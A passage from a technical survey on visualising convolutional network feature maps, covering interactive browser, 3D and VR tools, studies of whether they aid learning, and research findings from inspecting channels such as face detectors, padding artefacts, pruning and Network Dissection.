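    cv2.imshow("conv5", (mosaic / LIMIT).clamp(0, 1).numpy())
```

The program reverses OpenCV's blue, green, red colour order because this version of AlexNet takes red first. The fixed limit prevents one channel's brightness from changing when another becomes active. To run the network on a GPU, the programmer has to move the model and the prepared image there and add `.cpu()` before `.numpy()` in the last line. The program then copies one finished mosaic per frame to the CPU instead of 256 separate maps.

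## Browser and 3D displays of a whole network

Some teaching tools draw every layer of a network at once, with lines for the connections, so a user can follow a response from the pixels to the class scores. With a viewer that shows one layer at a time, such as the Deep Visualization Toolbox, the user has to remember the previous layer and guess which of its maps contributed to the one on the screen.

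Drawing every connection only works for small networks. In CaffeNet, each of the 384 filters in conv3 takes all 256 incoming channels as input, so joining every map to its inputs would take 98,304 lines for that layer alone. Joining individual units would take about 105 million lines in conv1, which has 290,400 units with 363 inputs each.

Imperial College London's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)*, a browser demo for handwritten digits, has only four filters in its first convolutional layer and eight in its second, so all its maps fit on one screen. The user can also step through training, starting from random weights. At that stage, the digit usually remains recognisable in the first layer's maps, because a 3×3 filter with random weights adds up nine slightly shifted copies of it at different strengths. The description of the maps as "noisy, meaningless" in the demo's instructions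 is therefore too strong for the first layer. Recognising the input in a map is not evidence that the filter has learned anything.

### Harley's digit recogniser

*An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Harley, 2015) presents a 3D browser display of a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The user writes a digit on a drawing pad, and the network runs again after every stroke. An early version had a "Go" button, but test users didn't understand why nothing happened when they finished drawing, so Harley removed the button.

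The display stacks the layers vertically, with the pixels at the bottom and ten units for the digits 0 to 9 at the top. Each unit is a separate node, coloured by its activation. The filter and window sizes in the paper imply that the network has 9,134 nodes, just over half of them in the six 28×28 maps of the first convolutional layer. Each node in those maps has 25 inputs, so drawing all of that layer's connections would take 117,600 lines and fill the space between the layers.

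Harley's solution is to draw the lines for one node at a time, when the user points at it. In the convolutional layers, every node in a map connects to the layer below in the same pattern, so after pointing at a few nodes, a user can work out where the other lines would go. Clicking a node shows its numerical inputs, its output and the calculation between them. For a convolutional node, the display also shows the filter and the patch of the image beneath it, so a student could check the dot product by hand.

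The drawing pad lets users run small experiments. If a user gradually changes a 1 into a 2, the "1" node at the top fades and the "2" node brightens. The pad has more pixels than the network's input, so the software shrinks the drawing first, and the bottom layer shows which details survive. Each update took 36 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer. On an iPad 2 it took about 250 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for a user to connect a stroke with its effect.

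### CNN Explainer

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) draws each channel as one square tile, so it needs far fewer marks on the screen. The paper calls each tile a "neuron", although the largest tiles contain 3,844 units. The tool developed from a prototype that *CNN 101* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2020) described earlier that year.

The network inside it, Tiny VGG, sorts 64×64 colour photographs into ten classes, including pizza, koala and school bus. It classified 70.8% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. It has four convolutional layers of ten channels, each followed by ReLU, and max pooling after the second and fourth. The activation maps shrink from 62×62 after the first convolution to 13×13 after the last pooling layer. The overview has 113 tiles, including the three input colour channels and the ten outputs, and 490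 connections. The network has only about 20,000 weights and biases, so the browser can download it quickly and run it without a server.

Hovering over a tile in the overview highlights the lines from its inputs. Clicking a convolutional tile opens an animation that splits the convolution into steps. The tool slides one slice of the filter over each incoming map and draws each result as a separate intermediate map. It then adds these maps and the bias to get the final map. A forward hook on the layer could not capture the intermediate maps, because the layer outputs only the final map.

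CNN Explainer colours negative values red, positive values blue and zero white, so a student can see what ReLU does by looking for the red areas that disappear. If three incoming maps contribute 3, −5 and 0.5 at one position and the bias is 1, the total is −0.5, so that position is pale red in the convolution's tile and white in the ReLU tile beside it. Weights and biases have a separate yellow-to-green palette, whereas Harley uses the same colours for activations and connection strengths.

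Another click leads to the formula view, which shows the arithmetic for one position:

- For convolution, the user moves the window over the input or output grid, and the tool fills the dot product with the actual inputs and weights.
- For ReLU, it puts the selected activation into max(0, x).
- For max pooling, it shows the four numbers in a 2×2 window and picks out the largest.
- For softmax, it draws the ten class scores as circles in shades of orange and links each one to its term in the formula.

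ReLU and pooling tiles open directly in this view because each has only one incoming map. Before softmax, the network flattens the ten final 13×13 maps into a list of 1,690 numbers, a step that many diagrams leave out. The tool draws each number as a short coloured line and connects it to the selected class with a line coloured by its weight. Viewers can then see that a strong activation can lower a class's score.

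The user can also change the colour range. Wang and colleagues divide the network into four "units" (groups of layers, each starting with a convolution) and two "modules" of two units each. A range shared across a module lets the user compare its layers, while a separate range for each unit makes weaker activations easier to see. The same trade-off applies when choosing between shared and separate ranges for the maps in a mosaic.

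Users can upload their own photographs, and several participants in the tool's study experimented with this feature. One tried a picture of a bell pepper pizza, and the network gave "bell pepper" 71% and "ladybug" 20%. Another uploaded a photograph of himself, which the network classified as an espresso, and he traced the activation maps backwards to look for the reason. Part of the explanation is that Tiny VGG has no "none of these" option, so softmax has to divide 100% among the ten classes.

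### TensorSpace and larger networks in 3D

CNN Explainer comes with one small network, but TensorSpace, a JavaScript library from 2018, can display many others. InfoQ's *TensorSpace.js Delivers Neural Network 3D Visualization Framework* (2018) lists examples from LeNet, an early digit recogniser, to VGG16 and ResNet-50. Zhu, one of TensorSpace's makers, explains that the programmer first prepares a trained model with several intermediate outputs, much as in Chollet's Keras notebook. TensorSpace then draws the layers as objects in a 3D scene, and the user can expand a layer to see its feature maps. The library's documentation also describes lines linking related layers and labels giving the maps' dimensions.

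Large networks are hard to display this way. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *3D Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in real-time and time*, Covrig reports that the browser froze when several layers of Inception-v3 were open at once. Covrig also found it almost impossible to distinguish the active units in the last layers, and notes that TensorSpace accepts only still images.

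His own program, CNN 3D Visualizer, runs on the desktop and takes video from a file or a webcam. It supports 17 standard Keras networks as well as the user's own. The user moves through the scene with the keyboard and clicks a feature map to see its name. The thesis gives inconsistent speeds for small networks, with 20 frames a second in one place and 60 for MobileNetV2 in another, but both places give at most about one frame a second for large networks. Much of the delay comes from packing the activations in Python and unpacking them in Unity, the game engine that draws the scene. To work around the delay, the program can record for up to six minutes and play the results back at up to seven frames a second.

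### What three dimensions hide

A 3D scene shows the shape of a layer's output well, but the activations themselves are harder to read. If each box's width and height represent the size of a layer's maps and its depth represents the number of channels, a viewer can quickly see the maps shrink and the number of channels grow from layer to layer.

Perspective leaves fewer pixels for maps that are farther away. A 55×55 map drawn 110 pixels wide has four pixels for each activation. At twice the distance, the map is 55 pixels wide and each activation gets one pixel. At four times the distance, about four activations share each pixel, so a small bright spot can disappear. Turning the map 60 degrees away from the viewer also halves its apparent width. If the program adds shading or fades distant objects, the colour on the screen no longer corresponds exactly to the activation.

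In a 3D display, maps in front also cover the ones behind. The user can move the camera to see the hidden maps, but can't compare them with maps that have left the view. A flat mosaic shows all its maps at the same size and angle. A large mosaic can also leave too few pixels for each map, but arranging the maps in 3D doesn't add pixels to the screen.

### Virtual reality

A virtual-reality headset makes it easier to look around obstacles, because the user can move their head. Meissler, Wohlan and colleagues (2019), in *Using Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in Virtual Reality for Machine Learning*, built a virtual room with a 3D model of a network on the floor. Each layer is a box whose size depends on the dimensions of its output. When the user selects a layer, the wall in front shows its input, operation and output, and the side walls give further detail. The filters and feature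 maps are shown as flat greyscale pictures, which avoids most of the problems of perspective.

| System | Networks | What the user sees | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorSpace | many, including the user's own | layers in a 3D scene that expand into feature maps | still images |
| CNN 3D Visualizer | 17 Keras networks and the user's own | feature maps in a 3D scene | video or webcam |
| Meissler and colleagues' room | a small example network | boxes for layers, with flat feature maps on the walls | a choice of still images |

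Other virtual-reality systems have different aims. *Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality* (2019) describes one in which users build a network by taking layers from a shelf and placing them in a row. Users can pass a hand along the row to see how the image changes from layer to layer. In *An Immersive Node-Link Visualization of Artificial Neural Networks for Machine Learning Experts*, Bellgardt, Scheiderer and Kuhlen draw convolutional networks as nodes and links, hypothesising that such diagrams could help experts as well as students. However, the review *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality* (2023) describes a small study of one tool in which users found it hard to understand how the layers related to one another.

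### Do these displays help people learn?

Before designing CNN Explainer, Wang and colleagues interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people who had already studied convolutional networks. The instructors taught with simple drawings and toy examples, and wanted an interactive tool that used real images. Survey participants said the calculations inside the layers were the hardest part, but they most wanted a visual tool to explain the network's structure. These answers are a good reason to combine an overview with formulas. However, ten of the 19 participants were PhD students, so the survey may have missed difficulties that make beginners give up.

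The researchers then watched 16 students use the finished tool in sessions of about 50 minutes. The students first received a five-minute introduction to convolutional networks and a three-minute tutorial on the tool. They then explored it freely while thinking aloud, and could ask questions. In the questionnaire at the end, every average rating except "easy to understand" was above 6 out of 7.

Animations received the highest rating, but observations suggest they explained less than the rating implies. Many students watched the window slide across the map but did not say they understood convolution until they had read the text or opened the formula view. One said it was "not easy to understand" from the animation alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the animation mainly helps students check an idea they have already formed, and say a controlled experiment would be needed to test this.

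One student understood max pooling but found it "counter-intuitive" that shrinking the maps makes the network better. Another asked why the layer doesn't take the minimum. This student said of the layers in general, "I know how to compute them", but didn't know why. The formula view shows which of four numbers is the largest, but not what would happen with a different rule. In Tiny VGG, pooling follows ReLU, so many windows contain at least one zero. Taking the minimum would turn all of those windows to zero and erase most small bright spots. A switch between maximum and minimum would let students see this. Wang and colleagues propose a similar option for ReLU, which would let users replace it with a linear function and watch the predictions change.

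The study did not test the students' knowledge, so it cannot show how much they learned. It also had no control group, so even a clear improvement could have come from the introduction, the accompanying article or the chance to question a researcher, and 50 minutes with a textbook might have worked better. The ratings do show that the students enjoyed the tool and felt that it helped, which matters if the aim is to keep them interested. *CNN 101* had proposed a stronger design, which would randomly assign students to the tool or to conventional materials and quiz them before and after. The later paper on CNN Explainer still lists a quantitative study as future work.

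A randomised study of a related tool shows that a questionnaire without a quiz can miss differences in understanding. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), from the research group behind CNN Explainer, presents a browser display of a language model. Its 90 participants, who knew little about generative AI, studied the tool, a blog post or a video for up to 45 minutes, then answered seven multiple-choice questions without access to the material. The tool group averaged 73.3%, significantly more than either of the others. The video group rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool group did, but scored as low as the blog group on the quiz.

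The result is encouraging for interactive displays, but the researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, partly for failing questions about their assigned material, so the three groups may no longer have been comparable. They tested only whether their own tool did better, and they gave the quiz straight after the session, so it didn't measure what people remembered a week later. The tool also explains how a model processes text. Students may not learn as much from feature maps, which are easy to look at but, as the max pooling example shows, hard to see the purpose of without an explanation.

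The evidence for virtual reality is weaker. Meissler and colleagues asked 14 people to rate their knowledge before the session, again after reading an introductory text, and again after using the headset. The ratings rose, and participants said they could concentrate better than at a desktop computer. The researchers acknowledge that extra time with the topic might explain the improvement. They also write that the study "definitely shows" that virtual reality does not distract people from learning, but it can't show that because it had no desktop group and did not test what participants had learned. Half of the participants thought the same visualisation could work as a desktop application.

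CNN Explainer did less well in a more recent comparison than in its own study. For *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) had 31 graduate students try seven visualisation tools for five to seven minutes each. CNN Explainer scored 65.5 out of 100 for usability, slightly below the scale's average of 68, while the researchers' own tool, NeuroViz, scored 81.0. They describe this difference as narrowly missing statistical significance, but they corrected for multiple comparisons twice, and the difference is significant with a single correction.

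The low score may partly reflect the short sessions, since CNN Explainer has several levels of detail and some students in its original study needed guidance to get started. The participants who gave that score ranked it equal to NeuroViz for clarity, and eight said they would use CNN Explainer regularly. NeuroViz doesn't support convolutional networks, so the two tools teach different material. Like the original study, this one measured opinions and did not test what the students had learned.

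## What researchers have found by watching many channels together

Most published mosaics of feature maps are illustrations. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026), which describes a small network for recognising plant diseases, shows the first 16 channels of each of the eight convolutional layers for one selected photograph. The paper presents the mosaic as "qualitative evidence" that the network has learned a meaningful hierarchy, from edges in the early layers to diseased areas in the last ones. This evidence is weak without a mosaic from an untrained network for comparison, because early layers with random weights also produce recognisable outlines. One photograph also can't show how a channel responds to others.

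Mosaics are more informative when researchers notice something unexpected and then test it or change the network. Most such reports are still single cases that the researchers chose themselves, and researchers who learned nothing from a mosaic would have had little to publish. These cases therefore show what looking at activations can reveal, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

### Channels for things the network was never asked to name

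Yosinski and colleagues moved around in front of their camera and found that conv5 channel 151 was active wherever a face appeared, even though ImageNet has no class for faces. The channel stayed active as the size, pose and lighting of the face changed. It also responded to a cat's face and to lions in a photograph, although the nine images that activate it most all show humans.

Using live activations together with synthesised images, they also found channels in conv4 and conv5 that seemed to detect text, flowers and fruit. They think the network learns such concepts because these provide partial information that helps it choose a class. A face, for example, probably makes "neck brace" more likely and "computer keyboard" less likely.

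Yosinski and colleagues were surprised at how local these representations seemed. If the network represented faces only as a pattern spread over many channels, no single tile would show activity that moved with a face. They add that some channels don't correspond to natural parts of objects, so the network's features may differ from the categories people use. They also suggest that a new classifier built on conv4 or conv5 might do better if training favoured a few strong connections over many weak ones, but they did not test this. Testing whether channel 151 responds to faces as such requires many labelled images.

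A channel can be easy to interpret and still be of little use. In *DeepEyes*, Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018) present a tool that summarises activations while a network trains. They used it on a version of AlexNet being retrained to recognise photographic styles such as "Romantic" and "Vintage". The fifth convolutional layer still had a channel for human faces, but faces occur in many styles, so the channel did little to distinguish between styles. Patches from "Geometric Composition" photographs, which have large areas of uniform colour, hardly activated any channel in that layer. The researchers concluded that the layer needed to learn new patterns.

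### What a camera adds to a gallery

Conv5 channel 2 is the best example of what a fixed gallery can leave out. Its top nine images contain dog faces, but the live display showed that it also responded to flowers on a blanket at the bottom and right of a picture of a cat. The synthesised images for the channel hinted at flowers, but the deconvolutions of the top images contained none.

A gallery of the images that activate a channel most can easily leave out a second kind of image that the channel also responds to. Suppose dog faces drive a channel as high as 100, while flowers never drive it above 80. If at least nine dog photographs exceed 80, a gallery of the top nine images will contain only dogs, even if thousands of flower photographs reach 80. An activation of 80 could still have a large effect on the next layer.

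With a camera, a viewer who suspects that a channel responds to faces can test this by turning away, covering their eyes or holding up a printed portrait. If the tile goes dark when a sheet of paper hides the face, the face probably mattered, but the paper and the hand holding it are also new to the scene. Holding the same paper beside the face checks whether they caused the change. The viewer can also combine objects, such as adding a coffee cup to see whether the response to the face weakens.

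The viewer can also compare how all 256 channels respond to the same frame. A face in front of a webcam usually comes with shoulders, and Yosinski and colleagues found conv5 channels that seemed to detect those too. A viewer who moves closer until only the face is in view can see which tiles go dark. Separate galleries for each channel don't allow this comparison, because each contains different photographs.

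Testing a channel with a camera can also miss things it responds to, because people try only what they think of and have at hand. A viewer who has decided that a channel detects dogs has no particular reason to hold up a flower. The search for top images covers the whole training set, which mostly shows things people don't have at hand, so the two methods work best together.

### Steady maps and unsteady probabilities

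Using live video, Yosinski and colleagues also noticed that the network's class probabilities could fluctuate, which a single still image could not have revealed. On photographs from the web, the network was often correct, with a probability near 1. When they pointed the webcam at a person with no ImageNet object in view, no class had a high probability, as expected. The researchers had thought the probabilities might stay low and steady, but they kept changing, often because of camera noise alone.

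Softmax accounts for part of the difference. Raising one class's score by 0.5 moves its probability from 99% to only 99.4%, but from 10% to about 15%. The same noise in the scores therefore changes the probabilities much more when no class is clearly ahead.

The fc6 and fc7 layers, which come before softmax, were also sensitive to small changes, so softmax can't be the whole explanation. Much of conv5 was steadier, and its channels for faces, shoulders and text kept responding as people and objects moved. This fits later measurements of other networks by Azulay and Weiss, who found that classifiers built on deeper layers were more sensitive to one-pixel shifts.

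The comparison between conv5 and the later layers was made by eye, and small changes may be easier to see in a plot of fc6 than in conv5's 256 grey tiles. A fairer test would record every layer over a hundred frames of a still scene, with the camera's exposure locked, and compare each layer's variation across those frames with its variation between different scenes. An unstable class label in a live viewer doesn't mean that everything inside the network is unstable.

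### Finding a goal and a plan in still maps

Games are a good setting for studying feature maps because researchers can move one object and keep everything else the same. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network of 15 convolutional layers that guides an agent through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes still went to that corner.

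Researchers studying a maze-solving network drew the 128 maps of a layer about halfway through it, each with 16×16 units, and compared still maps of the same maze with the cheese in different places. By eye, they identified 11 channels whose activations followed the cheese. The network therefore represents the cheese in several channels, but not evenly across all 128.

To test this impression, they replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels carry the cheese's position, but they also seem to carry a little other information, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

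Mini and colleagues then changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting a unit in channel 55 to 5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step towards the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that they had not found.

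Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network is convolutional and recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. Its three main layers have 32 channels each, and each channel's activation map has one unit for every square of the board. They found that in some channels, a high activation on a square means that a box will later be pushed from that square in a particular direction. A viewer can therefore read a planned route from the bright squares of a few maps before the network makes the moves.

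They inspected all 96 channels and reported the ones that they could not interpret:

| What the channel seems to show | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the agent, in one direction | 10 |
| Future paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Position of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No pattern found | 21 |

The first three rows make up 59 "path channels". When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. The labels therefore reflect a real difference in what the channels do, although the other 37 also matter.

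The researchers also edited the maps to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels but only 53.2% with the agent channels, which affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 puzzle after the researchers strengthened, by a factor of 1.4, the filters that extend a path from one square to the next. A simple automatic labelling method gave similar results on four other trained networks, which makes the study much stronger than a report on a few attractive channels from a single network.

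### The frequencies missing from AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus redesigned AlexNet after studying pictures of its first-layer filters and deconvolution projections of its second layer, without using a live display. This is probably the best-known case of visualisation leading to a better network.

Most first-layer filters responded to either very fine or very coarse patterns, and few to patterns in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into false coarse ones because a layer samples the image too sparsely. For example, if a photograph has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a filter with a stride of 4 samples them at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. These pixels are at positions 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 within the stripe pattern. The response repeats only after 20 pixels, so the feature map shows stripes four times too wide.

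With a stride of 2, the samples fall at positions 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 0. They now cover two full stripes in 10 pixels, so the map keeps the correct spacing. In general, a stride of 4 can represent only patterns that repeat every 8 pixels or more, while a stride of 2 can represent patterns that repeat as often as every 4 pixels.

Cutting the stride to 2 and the filters to 7×7 gave the first layer more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and removed the aliasing from the second-layer projections. Top-one error on the validation photographs fell from 40.5% to 38.4%, and top-five error also fell, though the denser connections in later layers may explain part of both improvements. The smaller stride also enlarges each first-layer map from 55×55 to 110×110, which takes four times as many dot products to compute.

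Pictures of the filters during training showed that a few in the first layer had come to dominate the others, so Zeiler and Fergus scaled down any filter whose weights exceeded a fixed size. Projections made at different stages of training also showed that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50. If training stops early, the network may therefore have good edge detectors but poorly developed object detectors.

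### Lines that match nothing in the scene

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) started *Mind the Pad* with a traffic-light detector that found a clearly visible light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly up or down the image.

The researchers examined still feature maps from the detector's eleventh convolutional layer, which has 512 channels. Individual maps contained faint straight lines that matched nothing on the road. Averaging each channel over the entire test set blurred out the cars and buildings but left the lines, so the lines could not come from any one scene. To remove the scenes, they ran the network on an input of zeros. The lines appeared again, starting as a border one unit wide in the second layer and spreading inwards in later layers.

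The cause was zero padding, the border of zeros around a layer's input. The vertical edge filter from the first example, with its bias of −2, shows how it works. Suppose an earlier layer outputs 5 everywhere because the image is blank:

```
blank map with padding    after filter and ReLU
0 0 0 0 0 0                8  0  0  0
0 5 5 5 5 0               13  0  0  0
0 5 5 5 5 0                8  0  0  0
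0 5 5 5 5 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Inside the map, the left and right weights cancel. At the left edge, the negative weights multiply zeros and the positive ones multiply fives, so the middle total is 15 − 2 = 13. The filter has detected the edge between the image and its padding. At the right edge, the total is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. This leaves a bright line on one side of an otherwise blank picture, and the next layer processes that line like any other.

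In the traffic-light detector, the lines raised the "background" score and lowered the "traffic light" score in a band near the top of the image. A light inside this band scored only 7%, but the network detected it easily when the researchers shifted the whole scene up or down. When they placed a traffic light at many positions and mapped the scores, the detector failed in the same band seen in the feature maps.

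Replacing the zeros with a mirror image of the values near the border removed most of the lines, and the detector could then find lights in the former blind spot. After the detector was retrained with mirror padding, its average precision rose from 49.58% to 57% when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 0.5 on the standard measure, and from 3.7% to 8.44% when the threshold was 0.75.

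Padding can also make the filters themselves lopsided. Many networks take images of 224×224 pixels and shrink their maps with 3×3 filters that have a stride of 2. With one row of padding on each side, the input is 226 pixels wide. The filter's 112 positions cover only 2 × 111 + 3 = 225 pixels, so it never reaches the padding on the right or, likewise, at the bottom. During training, the filters are therefore applied to zeros more often at the top and left. A 225-pixel image avoids this, because 113 positions cover the full padded width of 227 pixels. Training with the larger size raised the top-one accuracy of all five networks tested by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, even though the extra pixels contained no new information.

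Later work suggests that the problem is common but varies between networks. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) proposes using activation patterns to find channels that respond to padding, and argues that most networks trained with fixed padding probably have some. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) tested a network that increases image resolution. The network had learned to compensate for the extra error near the border about equally with every padding method, including zeros. Better padding improved the results only slightly.

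*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examines a convolutional model of the visual cortex. When the researchers arranged the model's units by how they responded, one group responded strongly to every stimulus. They traced this group to padding at the edges of the feature maps, and it disappeared when they sampled units only from the centre. They kept these units in their analysis because the artefacts are part of how the model normally works. This makes sense for describing the model, but the group's origin in padding matters to anyone looking for parallels with real neurons.

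Running the network on a blank input takes one forward pass and is worth doing before interpreting any pattern near the edge of a map. In a live viewer, covering the camera lens does roughly the same test.

### Dead and duplicate channels

A channel that never responds contributes nothing to the prediction, and if two channels always respond alike, one is redundant. Both cases are easy to spot in a mosaic, so several researchers have used mosaics to make networks smaller.

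Pezzotti and colleagues' tool draws each channel as one cell, coloured by either its highest activation so far or how often it is strongly active. They tried it on a small handwritten-digit network that comes with Caffe. After 100 training steps, ten of the 20 channels in the first convolutional layer had very low activations, and several others were active on every input. The tool also showed dead and duplicate units in the first fully connected layer.

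The researchers cut the convolutional layer from 20 channels to 10 and the fully connected layer from 500 units to 100. Both designs reached 98.2% accuracy after 2,000 steps. Given the layer sizes in Caffe's example, the change reduces the weights from about 430,000 to about 94,000, but nearly all of the reduction comes from the fully connected layer. This shows that a smaller network is enough for this easy task. To show that the display had picked out the right channels, they would also have to remove ten channels at random and compare the results.

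Pezzotti and colleagues examined a network that looks for dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. Activations in its first fully connected layer already separated dividing cells from other images, so the researchers removed that layer and connected the output directly to the last convolutional layer. After retraining, accuracy was still 95.9% and predictions were much faster. The team that had built the network said it had independently reached the same conclusion after several trial-and-error changes to the design.

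*In situ TensorView* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that looks for duplicate channels. It adds up each channel's feature maps over a batch of images and calculates the correlation between every pair of channels. In a digit recogniser with 16 channels in its first layer, it found groups such as channels 3, 4 and 9, with correlations of about 0.97 to 0.99. The researchers kept one channel from each group and removed the others while training continued, which left 12 channels after five passes through the data. The network's final accuracy was 99.17%, but they didn't report the accuracy of the same network without pruning, so the effect of removing the channels is unknown.

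Their method for merging two channels uses the fact that the next layer multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If activations a₁ and a₂ are nearly equal, then:

w₁ · a₁ + w₂ · a₂ ≈ (w₁ + w₂) · a₁

The second channel can then be removed if its weight is added to the first one's. But highly correlated activations aren't necessarily equal. Map A from the display-scaling example and map B, which is 200 times weaker, have a correlation of exactly 1. If both weights are 1, activations of 10 in map A and 0.05 in map B should contribute 10.05 in total, but the merged channel contributes 20. Further training can correct such errors, and it may have done so here.

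Adding up the maps before comparing them can also make different channels look like duplicates. One channel might respond only to threes and another only to eights, yet both summed maps could be bright in the middle. Correlating the channels image by image would separate them.

Chen and colleagues also found apparent duplicates in the first layer of VGG16, including channels 8, 15 and 18, but did not try removing them. Some of the other maps looked like textures that were hard to compare by eye, so the researchers recommend plotting those maps' activation values.

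Dead channels can also result from a design fault, which pruning does not fix. *BenthicDINO* (2026), which adapts a newer convolutional network to sonar images, describes how this happened in ConvNeXt. When researchers trained ConvNeXt on images with parts hidden, some layers produced dead or saturated maps, and many channels became redundant. Its successor, ConvNeXt V2, adds a normalisation step that measures the overall strength of each map and rescales it relative to the other channels. This makes the channels compete, which revives the dead ones and keeps the maps varied during training.

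## Tests of whether a channel detects what it seems to detect

A few minutes at a webcam can't establish that conv5 channel 151 is a face detector, even if it lights up on one face after another. A face detector should respond to most faces, including those never shown to the camera, and seldom to anything else. The rest of the network should also use the response, since otherwise it only indicates faces to the person watching the screen.

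Researchers have tested all of these properties, mostly on AlexNet and related networks. The channels are usually worse detectors than their top images suggest, although the network does depend on many of them.

### How a perfect gallery can belong to a poor detector

Activations vary continuously, so a tester has to choose a threshold above which the channel counts as "firing". The hit rate is the share of face photographs that make the channel fire, and precision is the share of firings that come from a face.

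Suppose a collection has 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show faces, and a channel behaves like this:

| Threshold | Faces above it | Other photographs above it | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 90% |
| 30 | 400 | 300 | 57% | 40% |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 6% |

The channel is not a good face detector at any threshold, even though the 60 images that activate it most would all be faces. At the low threshold, 85% of its firings are false positives, and at the high one it misses 94% of faces.

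The low precision comes largely from the rarity of faces. At a threshold of 10, the channel fires on only 5% of the photographs without a face, but there are 99,000 of those. If half the photographs showed faces, its precision at the same threshold would be about 95%. A webcam usually points at a person, so a live viewer makes a face channel look more precise than it would be on images where faces are rare.

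### Naming channels from their top images

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network with the same layers as CaffeNet, trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels named only the scenes, not the objects in them.

One way to find out which part of a photograph drove a channel is to cover the photograph with an 11×11 patch at about 5,000 positions in turn and record how much the activation changes. In a network trained on ImageNet, the regions that affected the activation were about 60 pixels wide for conv4 and 70 for pool5, against theoretical receptive fields of 131 and 195. Conv5 lies between these two layers, so its cells probably depend on a region narrower than the 106 pixels that equal weights would give.

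Paid workers then looked at the relevant regions of each channel's top 60 images. They named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit and said whether the theme was simple, such as a colour, or complex, such as an object. Three images that clearly didn't belong were added to identify workers who weren't paying attention. If 50 of the 60 images fitted the label "lamp", the channel had a precision of 83%.

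About 60% of the channels in each layer had a precision score above 75%. In pool5 of the scene network, 141 of the 256 channels seemed to detect objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for different types of lamp. The number of channels for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). This is good evidence that the objects in the top images are related to the network's task. But the precision score covers only the top 60 images, so the channel in the table above would score 100%.

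### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a dataset called Broden. It contains about 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, so software can check whether a channel responds to the right part of an image as well as to the right image.

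The method runs every image through the network and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of a channel's activations exceed. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, keeps the pixels above the threshold and compares them with the pixels labelled for each concept. The score, called intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either, with both counts added up over the dataset:

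IoU = Σ |marked ∩ labelled| / Σ |marked ∪ labelled|

Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they use the one with the highest score. This threshold is low. If a channel marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of only eight pixels is enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042.

A much higher bar would be unreasonable because the threshold limits how many pixels a channel can mark. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a channel marks 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even if every marked pixel is correct. If the concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, the channel could not pass even the current bar. The real calculation leaves out images without labels of the relevant type, which shifts these limits somewhat. Bau and colleagues report that changing the bar alters the number of detectors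 but not how networks rank against one another. Their method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to confirming that a particular channel is a detector.

Human raters also checked the labels against 15 highly activating images per channel. Among the conv5 channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In conv1 the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden includes few labels for the simple patterns that conv1 channels detect. A channel can respond perfectly to a concept and still get no label if the dataset doesn't include that concept.

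### Rotating the channels

The same paper tests whether it makes sense to display channels individually. The next layer computes weighted sums of channels, so any random mixture of them might look just as meaningful, and people might find concepts in single channels only because those are what they examine.

Take one channel that responds to faces and another that responds to wheels. Rotating them by 45 degrees replaces their activations a and b with two mixtures:

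p = (a + b)/√2, q = (b − a)/√2

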